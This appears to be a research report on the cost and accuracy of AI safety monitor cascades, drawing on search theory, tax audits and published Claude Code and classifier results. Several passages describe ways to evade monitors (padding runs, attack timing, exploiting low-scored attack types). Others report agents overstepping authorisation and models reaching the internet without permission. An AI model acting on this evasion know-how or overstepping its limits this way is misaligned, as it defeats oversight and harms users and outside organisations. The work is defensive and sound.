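Cancelling an expensive verdict partway can make a much bigger difference than reordering. For example, suppose a planner has 100 objects of equal value to pack, each equally likely to take up no space or more than the whole bag. Without cancelling, the planner packs one object on average before an oversized one ends the process. If the planner can remove an object as soon as it starts to take up space, the average rises to about 50. *Approximation Algorithms for Correlated Knapsacks and Non-Martingale Bandits* (Gupta, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2011) gives methods for problems that allow cancelling and in which an object's value may depend on its size.

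Value probably does depend on size when a monitor reasons. In Leong's tests of OpenAI's o3, fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts still lacked a score at a cap of 100 tokens, compared with 55% of harmful ones. Harmful prompts were therefore at least 550 times as likely to run out of tokens. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than a third of the unfinished items would be harmful, so cancelling them to save money would discard some of the items most likely to be harmful. The operator should let such items continue or send them to reviewers. This assumes that live traffic resembles Leong's prompts.

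### What search theory adds

The US Navy faced a similar problem when it looked for submarines with too few ships and aircraft. Bernard Koopman wrote up the wartime research in 1946, and Koopman (1957) presented a revised account of the theory in the last of three papers called *The Theory of Search*. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the main results. If a searcher covers a region at random, the chance of finding a target that is there is

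1 − e^(−z)

where z is the area swept divided by the area of the region. Doubling the effort less than doubles the chance, because the searcher increasingly covers the same water again. For regions of equal size, each with probability p of containing the target, the best plan is

z = ln(p/λ) if p is greater than λ, and z = 0 if it isn't

The planner chooses λ so that the total effort matches the budget. Regions below the threshold get no effort at all.

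*An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) gives an example in which the target is in one of four equal cells, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The searcher has time to sweep an area equal to two cells. The table shows four of Braga's plans, plus the optimal plan from the formula.

| Plan | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|
| All effort in the likeliest cell | 34.6% |
| Equal effort in all four cells | 39.4% |
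| Equal effort in the best two | 44.3% |
| Effort proportional to probability in the best three | 45.0% |
| Optimal plan | 45.6% |

In the optimal plan, λ is 0.148 and the four cells get 50%, 35%, 15% and 0% of the effort. Searching only the most likely cell is worse than spreading the effort evenly. If the searcher avoids both extremes, the exact division makes little difference, so an operator with rough estimates can still get close to the best result.

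*On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) explains a more general theorem that Lawrence Stone published in 1975. The planner calculates how much a little more effort in each place would raise the chance of success per unit of cost. The search starts where that gain is highest, and the planner gradually lowers the minimum acceptable gain until the budget runs out. At every moment, this plan has the highest chance of success possible for the effort spent so far, so it is still the best plan if the budget is cut halfway through. A monitoring queue ordered by catches per dollar has the same advantage.

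Koopman's formula overestimates the value of having the same monitor check an item repeatedly. It assumes that each pass over an area is independent of earlier ones, but a language model that misses an item once will probably miss it again. After a monitor has checked an item once, the money is usually better spent on an unchecked item, or on checking the same item with a different monitor.

The plan is also only as good as the probabilities it is based on. Hong stresses that these represent the searcher's beliefs, and *On the nonexistence of a genuinely optimal solution to the search problem* (2023) likewise describes the best plan as the one that maximises the analyst's subjective probability of detection. If a monitor gives a type of attack low scores, the optimal plan spends nothing on it. Unlike a shipwreck, an attacker can exploit this by choosing that type of attack.

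### The long items that never get checked

Ranking by catches per dollar favours short items, and it can exclude long ones almost entirely. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 catches per dollar, or $5 per catch. An average conversation of 30 messages costs $0.005 to check, so it qualifies if its chance of being harmful is at least

0.2 × $0.005 / 0.9 = 0.11%

A 500-message agent run costs about 17 times as much to monitor if the monitor reads it once, and must be at least 1.9% likely to be harmful to be worth monitoring. If the monitor re-reads the full history after every message without caching, these figures rise to about 270 times and 30%.

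The ranking is correct if the probabilities are right and all misses are equally bad, but both assumptions are doubtful for long agent runs. An agent has more opportunity to do damage in 500 steps than in five, so the operator should assign a higher value to each catch in long runs. An agent or user could also avoid the expensive monitor by padding a run with harmless steps until it costs too much to check.

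Mistaken probabilities tend to persist because the operator rarely checks the items that would correct them. If a cheap monitor gives long runs low scores, the expensive one rarely reads them and finds few harmful cases among them. The next cheap monitor, if trained on those findings, will also learn to give long runs low scores.

### A reserved random sample

Tax authorities face the same problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits returns that look suspicious, but it also picks about 15,000 a year by stratified random sampling, which means dividing taxpayers into groups and drawing at random from each. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that picks suspicious returns.

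*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used audit data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one system could both recover unpaid tax and estimate underpayment among all taxpayers. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered money well but gave substantially biased estimates. Selecting a small number of returns at random greatly reduced the bias, though it couldn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

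Their own method can. It gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection, but keeps track of every return's chance and corrects for it afterwards. For a monitor, the same correction is

estimated number of harmful items = sum of 1/q over the harmful items found

where q is the chance that the item had of being checked. If the operator checks 10% of long runs and 1% of short chats at random, each harmful long run it finds stands for 10, and each harmful chat for 100. Every item needs some chance of a check, or its whole type drops out of the estimate. Very small chances make the estimate jumpy, because a single find then stands for thousands of items. Henderson and colleagues found the same trade-off: their method recovered about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more.

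Reserving $50 of the $1,000 budget pays for a sample of about 600 long agent runs at $0.083 each. Checking long runs becomes worthwhile when 1.9% of them are harmful, and at that rate the monitor should catch about 10 in the sample. Finding none would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower, at least for harm that this monitor can recognise. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor would also flag about six safe runs, so people need to read the flagged runs before calculating a rate.

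The same $50 would cover 10,000 average conversations and catch about nine harmful ones. Nine is enough for a rough estimate of the base rate, but too few to learn much about rare types of harm. The operator should therefore divide the sample by length, product and type of task, and take more of it from groups that the ranked list rarely covers.

A random check is also hard to evade, because nobody can learn in advance which items will be checked. It works best against repeated misconduct and is poor protection against an agent that needs to succeed only once. With a 1% sample and a recall of 90%, a single harmful run has a 0.9% chance of being caught, while someone responsible for 100 such runs has about a 60% chance of being caught at least once, if the verdicts are independent.

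### Busy hours, live blocking and later review

A budget based on average traffic can be too small at busy times. A million items a day averages 11.6 a second, but traffic might reach 30 a second for four hours and fall to 7.9 for the other twenty. A monitor that blocks harmful replies before users see them has to handle 30 a second. An operator with its own machines therefore needs about 2.5 times the capacity that average traffic requires, and most of it sits idle the rest of the day.

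Reviewing items later can spread the work out. With capacity for 12 items a second, a backlog of about 259,000 items builds up during the busy hours and takes another 17.5 hours to clear. The machines are almost always in use, so each verdict costs less, but some harmful items wait most of a day to be reviewed.

If live capacity is too small for the busy hours, the operator can raise λ then, so that only the highest-ranked items get the expensive check live, and queue the rest for later. An attacker might then choose the busiest hour, or create one by flooding the service. Keeping part of the random sample live at all hours makes this tactic less reliable.

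In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, separately from blocking interventions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters' blocking and the record of what they flagged. To investigate, Anthropic afterwards had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Reading only the human turns is one way to review every conversation within a fixed budget.

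The other investigation looked for test runs in which models had reached the open internet without authorisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the search found four incidents. In one, a model accessed other organisations' systems in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Scanning 481 million transcripts would cost about $96,000 with the $0.0002 monitor from the earlier example, and $2.4 million with the $0.005 one.

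Finding an incident seven months later can't undo it, though it can help prevent the next one. To rank live and later checks together, the operator can multiply each check's expected catches by the share of the harm that a catch would still prevent at that point. Anthropic charges half price for batches, so with equal recall, later review is better value if a later catch prevents more than half as much harm as a live one. If live blocking needs the fast mode, which costs four times the batch price, the break-even share is a quarter. Later review can easily reach that share when the harm builds up slowly, as with an account that sends spam for weeks. When an agent deletes a database in one step, live checks are a better use of the money because a later catch prevents almost none of the harm.

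## When does a chain of cheap and expensive monitors cost less than one monitor?

A cascade is a chain of monitors in which a later, more expensive monitor checks only the items that an earlier one passes on. The share of items that a stage passes on is its escalation rate. A cheap first stage can clear most traffic because most of it is plainly harmless.

### Cost and the break-even point

The operator pays for the first stage on every item and for the second stage on escalated items only. If c₁ and c₂ are the two costs per decision and e is the escalation rate, the average cost is

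cost = c₁ + e·c₂

This is cheaper than running the second monitor on everything when c₁ + e·c₂ < c₂, which means

e < 1 − c₁/c₂

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that answer questions. The cheap model has to settle more than c₁/c₂ of the questions by itself.

The two monitors in the $1,000 budget example cost $0.0002 and $0.005 per decision. The first costs 4% as much as the second, so a cascade costs less than the expensive monitor alone if it escalates fewer than 96% of decisions. At a 10% escalation rate, a million decisions cost $700 instead of $5,000.

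The condition is harder to meet when the two prices are close. In ScopeJudge, GLM-5.2, given the agent's earlier calls, cost $3.22 per 1,000 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8, given the user's request, cost $4.20. Running GLM first would save money only if it escalated fewer than 23% of calls. It flagged 13.3%, so the cascade would cost about $3.78, a saving of 10%. But violations that GLM missed would never reach Opus, and every escalated call would have to wait for two verdicts.

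### Recall and false alarms when both monitors must flag

In the simplest cascade, the first monitor clears an item or passes it on, and the operator acts only if the second monitor flags it too. Recall is then

R = R₁ × (share of the unsafe items flagged by the first monitor that the second also flags)

That share can't be more than 100%, so R can't be higher than R₁. The second monitor can only catch items that the first one sends to it.

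The first stage therefore needs a lower threshold than it would if used alone. The cheap monitor in the budget example had 60% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. This table shows the effect of lowering its threshold, assuming that one item in a thousand is harmful, that the scores of harmful and safe items follow bell curves of equal width, and that the second monitor catches 90% of the harmful items it receives.

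| Safe items escalated | First-stage recall | Recall of the cascade | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 54% | $253 |
| 5% | 83% | 74% | $454 |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | $704 |
| 30% | 98% | 88% | $1,703 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 90% | $2,702 |
| No first stage | | 90% | $5,000 |

Going from 1% to 10% costs $451 and gains 27 points of recall. Going from 10% to 50% costs about $2,000 and gains 8.

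The false-positive rate follows the same pattern. If the two monitors' errors are independent, both rates are simple products:

R = R₁R₂ and F = F₁F₂

In the 10% row, the first monitor has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If the second has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the cascade has 81% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The cascade produces 999 false alarms in a million items, compared with 9,990 from the second monitor alone.

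Monitors often make the same mistakes, however. If r is the correlation between their verdicts on unsafe items, recall becomes

R = R₁R₂ + r·√(R₁(1 − R₁)·R₂(1 − R₂))

The same formula gives the false-positive rate if F replaces R and r is measured on safe items. When the two monitors miss the same harmful items, the chain misses fewer in total, so recall rises slightly. But their false alarms also overlap, so the second monitor removes fewer of them.

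| Correlation | Recall of the cascade | False alarms per million | Recall of the second monitor alone with as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 999 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 3,981 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 82.8% | 6,963 | 87% |

The last column shows how the expensive monitor would do on all traffic if the operator raised its threshold until it gave as many false alarms as the cascade, again assuming bell curves. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the cascade is more accurate than the expensive monitor because it combines two separate sources of evidence. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors cancels that advantage. The errors of the nine models in Kohli's study had an average correlation of 0.39, though on a different task, so independence is an optimistic assumption. The cascade costs $704 in every row because the escalation rate depends only on the first monitor.

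### Escalating only the uncertain middle

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has two thresholds. It clears items whose probe score is below the lower one, flags items above the upper one at once, and sends only those in between to a language model. Its recall is

R = (share of unsafe items above the upper threshold) + (share in the middle) × (second monitor's recall on those)

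The first monitor still limits what the chain can catch, because the second monitor never reads anything scored below the lower threshold. But the second monitor can no longer overrule the first monitor's confident flags, whether they are correct or false alarms.

The invented monitor in the budget section shows how much damage that can do. It gave scores above 0.95 to 150 harmful and 5,000 safe conversations, and between 0.5 and 0.95 to 600 harmful and 24,000 safe ones. Suppose the second monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both score ranges.

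| Items escalated | Second verdicts | Their cost | Catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores above 0.5 | 29,750 | $149 | 675 | 290 |
| Scores from 0.5 to 0.95 | 24,600 | $123 | 690 | 5,240 |

Escalating only the conversations with middle scores saves $26 and catches 15 more harmful conversations, but reviewers have to read about 330 extra flags for each additional harmful conversation caught.

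The problem is that the scores aren't calibrated. If they were, 95% of the items that score 0.95 would be harmful, so few false alarms would skip the second reading. But in this example, only 2.9% of the conversations above 0.95 are harmful. This can happen even with a monitor that was calibrated on its test set, because calibration depends on the base rate. If half the test items are harmful, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same score means odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9%.

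Reasoning monitors are a poor choice for the first stage of this design because many of their false alarms score close to 1 and would skip the second reading.

An operator can repair calibration with labelled examples that reflect live traffic, but this does not fix poor discrimination, meaning an inability to tell one item from another. Elbakoury and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model that answers 90% of requests correctly and a large one that answers 99% correctly. If nothing distinguishes one request from another, a program that predicts a 90% chance of success for each request is perfectly calibrated. But to reach 98% accuracy it has to send 88.9% of requests to the large model, so it saves almost nothing. Similarly, a monitor that gave every item a score of 0.001 would be calibrated at a base rate of 0.1%, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish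 between items.

### Face detection

Cascades have a long history in machine learning. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used one to find faces in photographs. Its detector examines small square windows at many positions and sizes, hardly any of which contain a face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows, or about one per 148,000.

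The first stage of Viola and Jones's face detector computed two features, each a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. One responded to the eyes being darker than the cheeks. Viola and Jones lowered the stage's threshold until it kept every face in a validation set, and it still rejected 60% of the other image windows. Later stages were more complex but processed fewer windows. The full detector had 38 stages and over 6,000 features, yet an average window needed only 10 feature evaluations. It processed 15 images a second on an ordinary computer of the time, and was about 15 times faster than their implementation of an earlier detector.

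In a later journal article, Viola and Jones set out the arithmetic. If stage i keeps a share dᵢ of the faces that reach it and a share fᵢ of the other windows, the whole chain has

recall = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of the rest give

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% and 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%

If the stages all cost the same, an average window goes through 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.4 of them.

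Multiplying these rates doesn't require independent errors, because each rate applies only to windows that passed the earlier stages. A 30% false positive rate is hard to achieve at the tenth stage, when the only windows left are those that look most like faces. Viola and Jones dealt with this by training each stage on the false positives of the stages before it. In one experiment, a cascade of ten classifiers with 20 features each was about as accurate as a single classifier with 200 features, and nearly ten times faster.

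An operator who puts one ready-made language model after another doesn't get this benefit, since the second may well flag most of the safe items that the first flagged wrongly. Fine-tuning the second monitor on the first one's false alarms should help. The first monitor may need special training too. Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* starts from the point that learning algorithms are usually designed for low overall error, whereas a stage in a cascade needs an extremely high detection rate and can tolerate many false positives.

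### The cheapest order for a series of tests

Operations researchers studied a similar problem in factories decades earlier. An inspector runs several tests on an item and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that Price formally stated the problem of finding the cheapest order in 1959. If test j costs cⱼ and ends the process with probability qⱼ, the expected cost is

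c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)c₃ + …

Price calculated this for every possible order. Mitten then proved that it is enough to divide each test's cost by its chance of ending the process and start with the smallest ratio.

Swapping two neighbouring tests shows why. Running test i before test j costs cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)cⱼ, and the reverse order costs cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)cᵢ. Running i first is cheaper when qᵢcⱼ > qⱼcᵢ, or equivalently when cᵢ/qᵢ < cⱼ/qⱼ.

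In a cascade where every monitor must flag an item, the process ends when one of them clears it. Here is an example with three monitors:

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 items | Share of items it clears | Cost divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 20% | 5.0 |
| B | $3 | 90% | 3.3 |
| C | $10 | 95% | 10.5 |

The rule puts B first, then A, then C, at a cost of

3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = $3.90

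Starting with A, the cheapest monitor, costs $4.20, which is more than the best order costs because A clears too few items. The worst order, C, A, B, costs $10.17. The order changes the cost but not which items are flagged, because the chain flags an item only if all three monitors do.

If a single flag is enough to decide the outcome, the process ends at the first flag, and the operator should instead divide each monitor's cost by its chance of flagging an item. This saves very little when flags are rare. If the first monitor flags 1% of traffic, the second must check the other 99%, so the two cost an average of c₁ + 0.99c₂ per item. When harm is rare, a chain saves money by clearing items early.

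*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that, for a majority vote of three monitors, the best monitor to run first is one that is among the two lowest both in cost per chance of clearing and in cost per chance of flagging.

All these rules assume that the monitors' verdicts are independent. When they aren't, Ünlüyurt explains, finding the cheapest order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This matters little for a short chain. Four monitors have only 24 possible orders, so an operator can run all four on a sample of traffic, record the verdicts and work out what each order would have cost.

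### Inspecting shipping containers

A more flexible system chooses the next test based on the results so far. In 2003, Stroud and Saeger applied this idea to ports, where inspectors look for nuclear material in shipping containers but can't open every one. Each of their inspection plans is a decision tree whose branches end in either releasing the container or opening it.

*Experimental Analysis of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms for Port of Entry*, by Anand, Madigan and colleagues, describes the method and tests how much its results depend on guesswork. Four sensors can be arranged into 1,079,779,602 trees. Stroud and Saeger cut these to 11,808 by requiring that every sensor be able to affect the decision and that an alarm never make a container less suspicious. For each remaining tree, they added up the expected costs of using the sensors, opening harmless containers and missing a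 bomb.

Anand and colleagues varied the cost of missing a bomb from $25 million to $500 billion, the cost of opening a container needlessly from $180 to $720, and the chance of a bomb from 3 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. With three sensors there are 60 possible trees, and only three were ever the cheapest. One opened the container if any sensor raised an alarm. Another opened it if one particular sensor raised an alarm or if both of the others did.

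These two trees are nearly the opposite of a cascade in which every stage must flag, because a miss costs so much. In Stroud and Saeger's figures, each container let through unchecked carries a 3 in 100 million chance of a $50 billion loss. That is an expected loss of $1,500, while opening the container costs $600. An operator who fears a similar catastrophe from an AI agent should be equally wary of letting a cheap monitor clear items alone.

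The choice of tree depended more on the sensors' thresholds. When Anand and colleagues varied the thresholds, 15 of the 60 three-sensor trees and 244 of the four-sensor trees came first at some setting. So an operator needs to choose a cascade's thresholds and structure together.

Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues (2006), in *Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies*, allowed several thresholds per sensor and random mixtures of trees. Boros, Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal sequential inspection policies*, went on to calculate the whole frontier of cost and detection, which avoids having to price a missed bomb. Their method builds policies backwards:

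1. Start with two policies, releasing every container and opening every container.
2. Put a sensor in front, and assign each of its possible readings to one of the policies found so far.
3. Discard every policy that another policy, or a mixture of others, dominates.
4. Repeat with the remaining sensors.

They also proved that, in the best policy, a more suspicious reading never leads to a follow-up with a lower detection rate than a less suspicious reading does, if both follow-ups are available for both readings.

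The main example has four hypothetical sensors that cost $0.32, $0.92, $57 and $176 per use. Opening a container costs $600 and always reveals whether it is dangerous. The earlier linear program's policy detected 81.5% of dangerous containers at an average cost of $12.06 per container. With finer thresholds, the 2010 method reached the same detection rate for $11.87. Opening 81.5% of containers at random would cost $489 per container on average. An average below $12 means that at most about one container in five can reach the $57 sensor, so the two cheapest sensors must clear most containers.

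Real sensors might do much worse than those in the example, which assumes bell-shaped readings and independent errors. The researchers call independence the less self-evident of their assumptions. They also assume that repeating a test on the same container gives the same result, which suits language models quite well.

### Why escalated items cost more than average

The formula c₁ + e·c₂ is correct only if c₂ is the second monitor's average cost on escalated items. An operator who measures c₂ on all traffic will underestimate it, because the first monitor escalates the harder items, and a reasoning monitor usually generates more text on those.

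Suppose a reasoning monitor writes 200 tokens on each easy item, which make up 95% of traffic, and 2,000 on each of the hard 5%, for an average of 290. If a first stage escalates all the hard items and an equal number of easy ones, 10% of traffic in total, the average escalated item takes 1,100 tokens.

| | Tokens per item of traffic | Output cost per million items at $0.50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
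| Reasoning monitor on everything | 290 | $145 |
| Cascade, forecast from the overall average | 29 | $14.50 |
| Cascade, actual | 110 | $55 |

The bill is nearly four times the forecast, and the saving on the second monitor's output is 62% instead of 90%.

A more reliable formula uses s, the share of the second monitor's full-traffic bill that comes from the items the first stage escalates:

cost = c₁ + s·c₂

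The cascade saves money when c₁ < (1 − s)·c₂, where c₂ is the second stage's average cost over all traffic and s is the share of that cost that comes from escalated items. In other words, the first stage has to cost less than running the second stage on the items that the first one clears. In the example, s is 38% although the escalation rate is only 10%, so the limit is $90 per million items. The simple formula would have given $130.

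The error can be far larger. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a service that sends 2% of its requests to a model that costs 25 times as much per token. Using the expensive model for everything would cost 16.9 times as much if all requests were equally long, but only 1.46 times as much if each request in that 2% used 100 times as many tokens as each of the others.

An operator can avoid this error by running the second monitor on a few hundred items that the first stage has escalated and averaging the cost per item. The operator needs to repeat the measurement whenever the first stage's threshold changes. A lower threshold escalates more items, including easier ones, so the average cost of an escalated item usually falls.

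The same selection affects accuracy. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, half of all questions are easy and half are hard. A small model answers all the easy ones correctly, and a checker passes exactly the hard half to a large model, which gets only 20% of them right. The cascade is therefore right on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of questions. The large model would get every easy question right, so its accuracy over all questions is 60%. Using that figure for the hard half would overestimate the cascade's accuracy as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. With monitors, the most likely effect is a higher false-positive rate, since the safe items that reach the second stage are those that look harmful.

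### When an extra stage pays

With three stages, comparing each monitor only with the next one can give the wrong answer. Elbakoury and colleagues show this with three models, A, B and C, that cost 1, 2 and 100 per request. A settles 10% of requests, B settles 80%, and C has to settle the remaining 10%. B could also correctly answer the requests that A settles, but B's checker would reject those answers and pass the requests on to C.

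By the two-stage rule, A isn't worth running before B. It settles only 10% of requests, and since it costs half as much as B it would have to settle more than 50%. But the full costs are

with A: 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8

without A: 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22

Without A, each request in the first group would go through both B and C at a cost of 102. A settles these requests, which make up 10% of the total, so it saves 10.2 per request averaged over all requests and costs only 1. The two-stage rule includes only the saving on B.

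A stage that never settles a decision only adds to the cost. If A never accepts an answer and B accepts 99%, the chain costs 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4, and removing A lowers that to 3. Even with A, the chain is 25 times cheaper than always using C, so a large overall saving doesn't prove that every stage lowers the cost. The reliable test is to calculate the cost of the whole chain with and without the stage, and to check the accuracy of both versions separately.

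The expensive last stage is often a human reviewer, so adding a monitor before it can lower the total cost even though computing costs rise. The monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 10,790 conversations in a million. Running an extra monitor on those at $0.005 each costs $54. If the extra monitor clears 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags, reviewers have 9,071 fewer conversations to read, which saves about $9,000 at $1 a review. But the 80 correct flags it clears become misses, so it is worth adding only if a miss costs less than about $113.

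## What have monitor cascades saved and lost in published tests and in use?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a two-stage monitor decides whether to approve these actions instead, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how many errors each stage makes.

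### A one-token filter before a reasoning monitor

Most of the agent's actions never reach the monitor. Fixed rules allow file reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and all other actions go to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is instructed to err towards blocking and first outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If the token is yes, the same model is given the same transcript again and told to reason carefully, and this second verdict determines whether the action is blocked.

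| | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked (10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

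The reasoning stage cleared about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms, or 95%. It also wrongly cleared five or six of the roughly 49 overeager actions that reached it (11%) and 39 of the 982 synthetic leaks (4%). In a million calls that included 1,000 overeager actions, adding the reasoning stage would prevent about 81,000 needless blocks and let through 104 more overeager actions than the filter alone.

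A single needless block does little harm, because the agent is given the reason and usually finds another way. But auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the filter alone, false alarms would reach that limit after an average of 235 calls, compared with 5,000 for the full pipeline. An agent that works unattended for hours therefore needs the second stage.

The 17% miss rate is 9 cases out of 52, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.) The second stage certainly adds misses, since it can only clear actions, but 52 cases are too few to show how many. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but for a different kind of harm.

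The filter caused only three or four of the nine misses, so having the monitor reason about every call would have lowered the miss rate to about 10% at best. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this error by rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

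### What the filter saves

If a reasoned verdict costs 20 times as much as the filter's, the pair costs

1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units per call

compared with 20 for reasoning about every call, a saving of 86%. The 20 is only an illustration. Both stages have to read the transcript, so the real ratio depends on how long the transcript is and how much of it is in the cache.

The prompts for the two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can read nearly all its input from the cache. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 tokens, of which 500 are new since the last check. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the costs would be:

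| Cost per 1,000 calls | 500 tokens of reasoning | 2,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about every call | $0.41 | $1.16 |
| Filter, then reasoning about 8.5% | $0.19 | $0.25 |
| The same without a shared cache | $0.26 | $0.33 |

The cascade saves 54% with short reasoning and 78% with long reasoning. It saves less than in the simple calculation because the filter has to read the input before producing its single token, and that reading isn't cheap. The time saving should be greater, since only one call in twelve has to wait for the reasoning.

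Anthropic also shortened the transcript, so the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Adding those made the monitor worse at spotting overeager actions, perhaps because it also read the agent's justifications. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

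### Auto mode as the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company also stopped charging users on those plans for the monitor's tokens and now pays for them itself.

The monitor now gets more context before the agent acts, including whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination and what unsaved work a command would discard. Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

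Anthropic also compared auto mode with the human approvals it replaces. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. If testers had also reviewed the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught only six more. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so engineers guarding a live database would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems.

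Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

The announcement doesn't give a new false-positive rate or escalation rate. The extra context makes each check longer, but it may also let the filter clear more actions, so its effect on cost per decision is unknown.

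### Probes as the first stage

Auto mode uses the same large model for both stages, so reading accounts for much of its cost. A probe avoids that cost by reusing the watched model's activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes as first stages for detecting requests about biological weapons. They started from a system in which Claude 3.5 Haiku filtered requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This filtering added about 25% to the cost of inference.

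One test of two-stage cascades used a classifier as large as the watched model as the second stage. It compared several first stages, including small language models, probes, and a copy of the watched model with only its last layer retrained. With either the retrained copy or the best probe as the first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the large classifier on everything, with no significant loss of accuracy.

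The best probe scores every token and keeps a running average that weights the newest token's score and the previous average equally. The running average's highest value becomes the score for the whole text. Using a simple average over all tokens did worse than even the smallest language model, because a few harmful sentences in a long text hardly change the simple average.

Cunningham and colleagues couldn't publish the real costs, so they used illustrative ones. They set the probe's cost at 0.1% of the large classifier's and the retrained layer's at 4.25%. With a total budget of 10% of the large classifier's cost, the probe leaves enough to escalate 9.9% of traffic, and the retrained layer 5.75%. The retrained layer still generally gave better results because it was more accurate. With budgets below 5%, the probe did better because the retrained layer used almost all of the budget by itself.

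Some of these cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. The researchers think the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false alarms than correct flags. They did not test attacks aimed directly at the first stage, and they warn that the advantage may not hold against them.

Anthropic later ran such a cascade on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

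| System | Computing (previous system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate monitors for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One monitor that reads each reply together with its prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a language model combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading replies in context increased computing by half, and the cascade was meant to reduce it. The cascade of two language models used 5.4 times less computing than the single monitor. The newer model in the second stage would have cut computing threefold by itself, so the cascade design and other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

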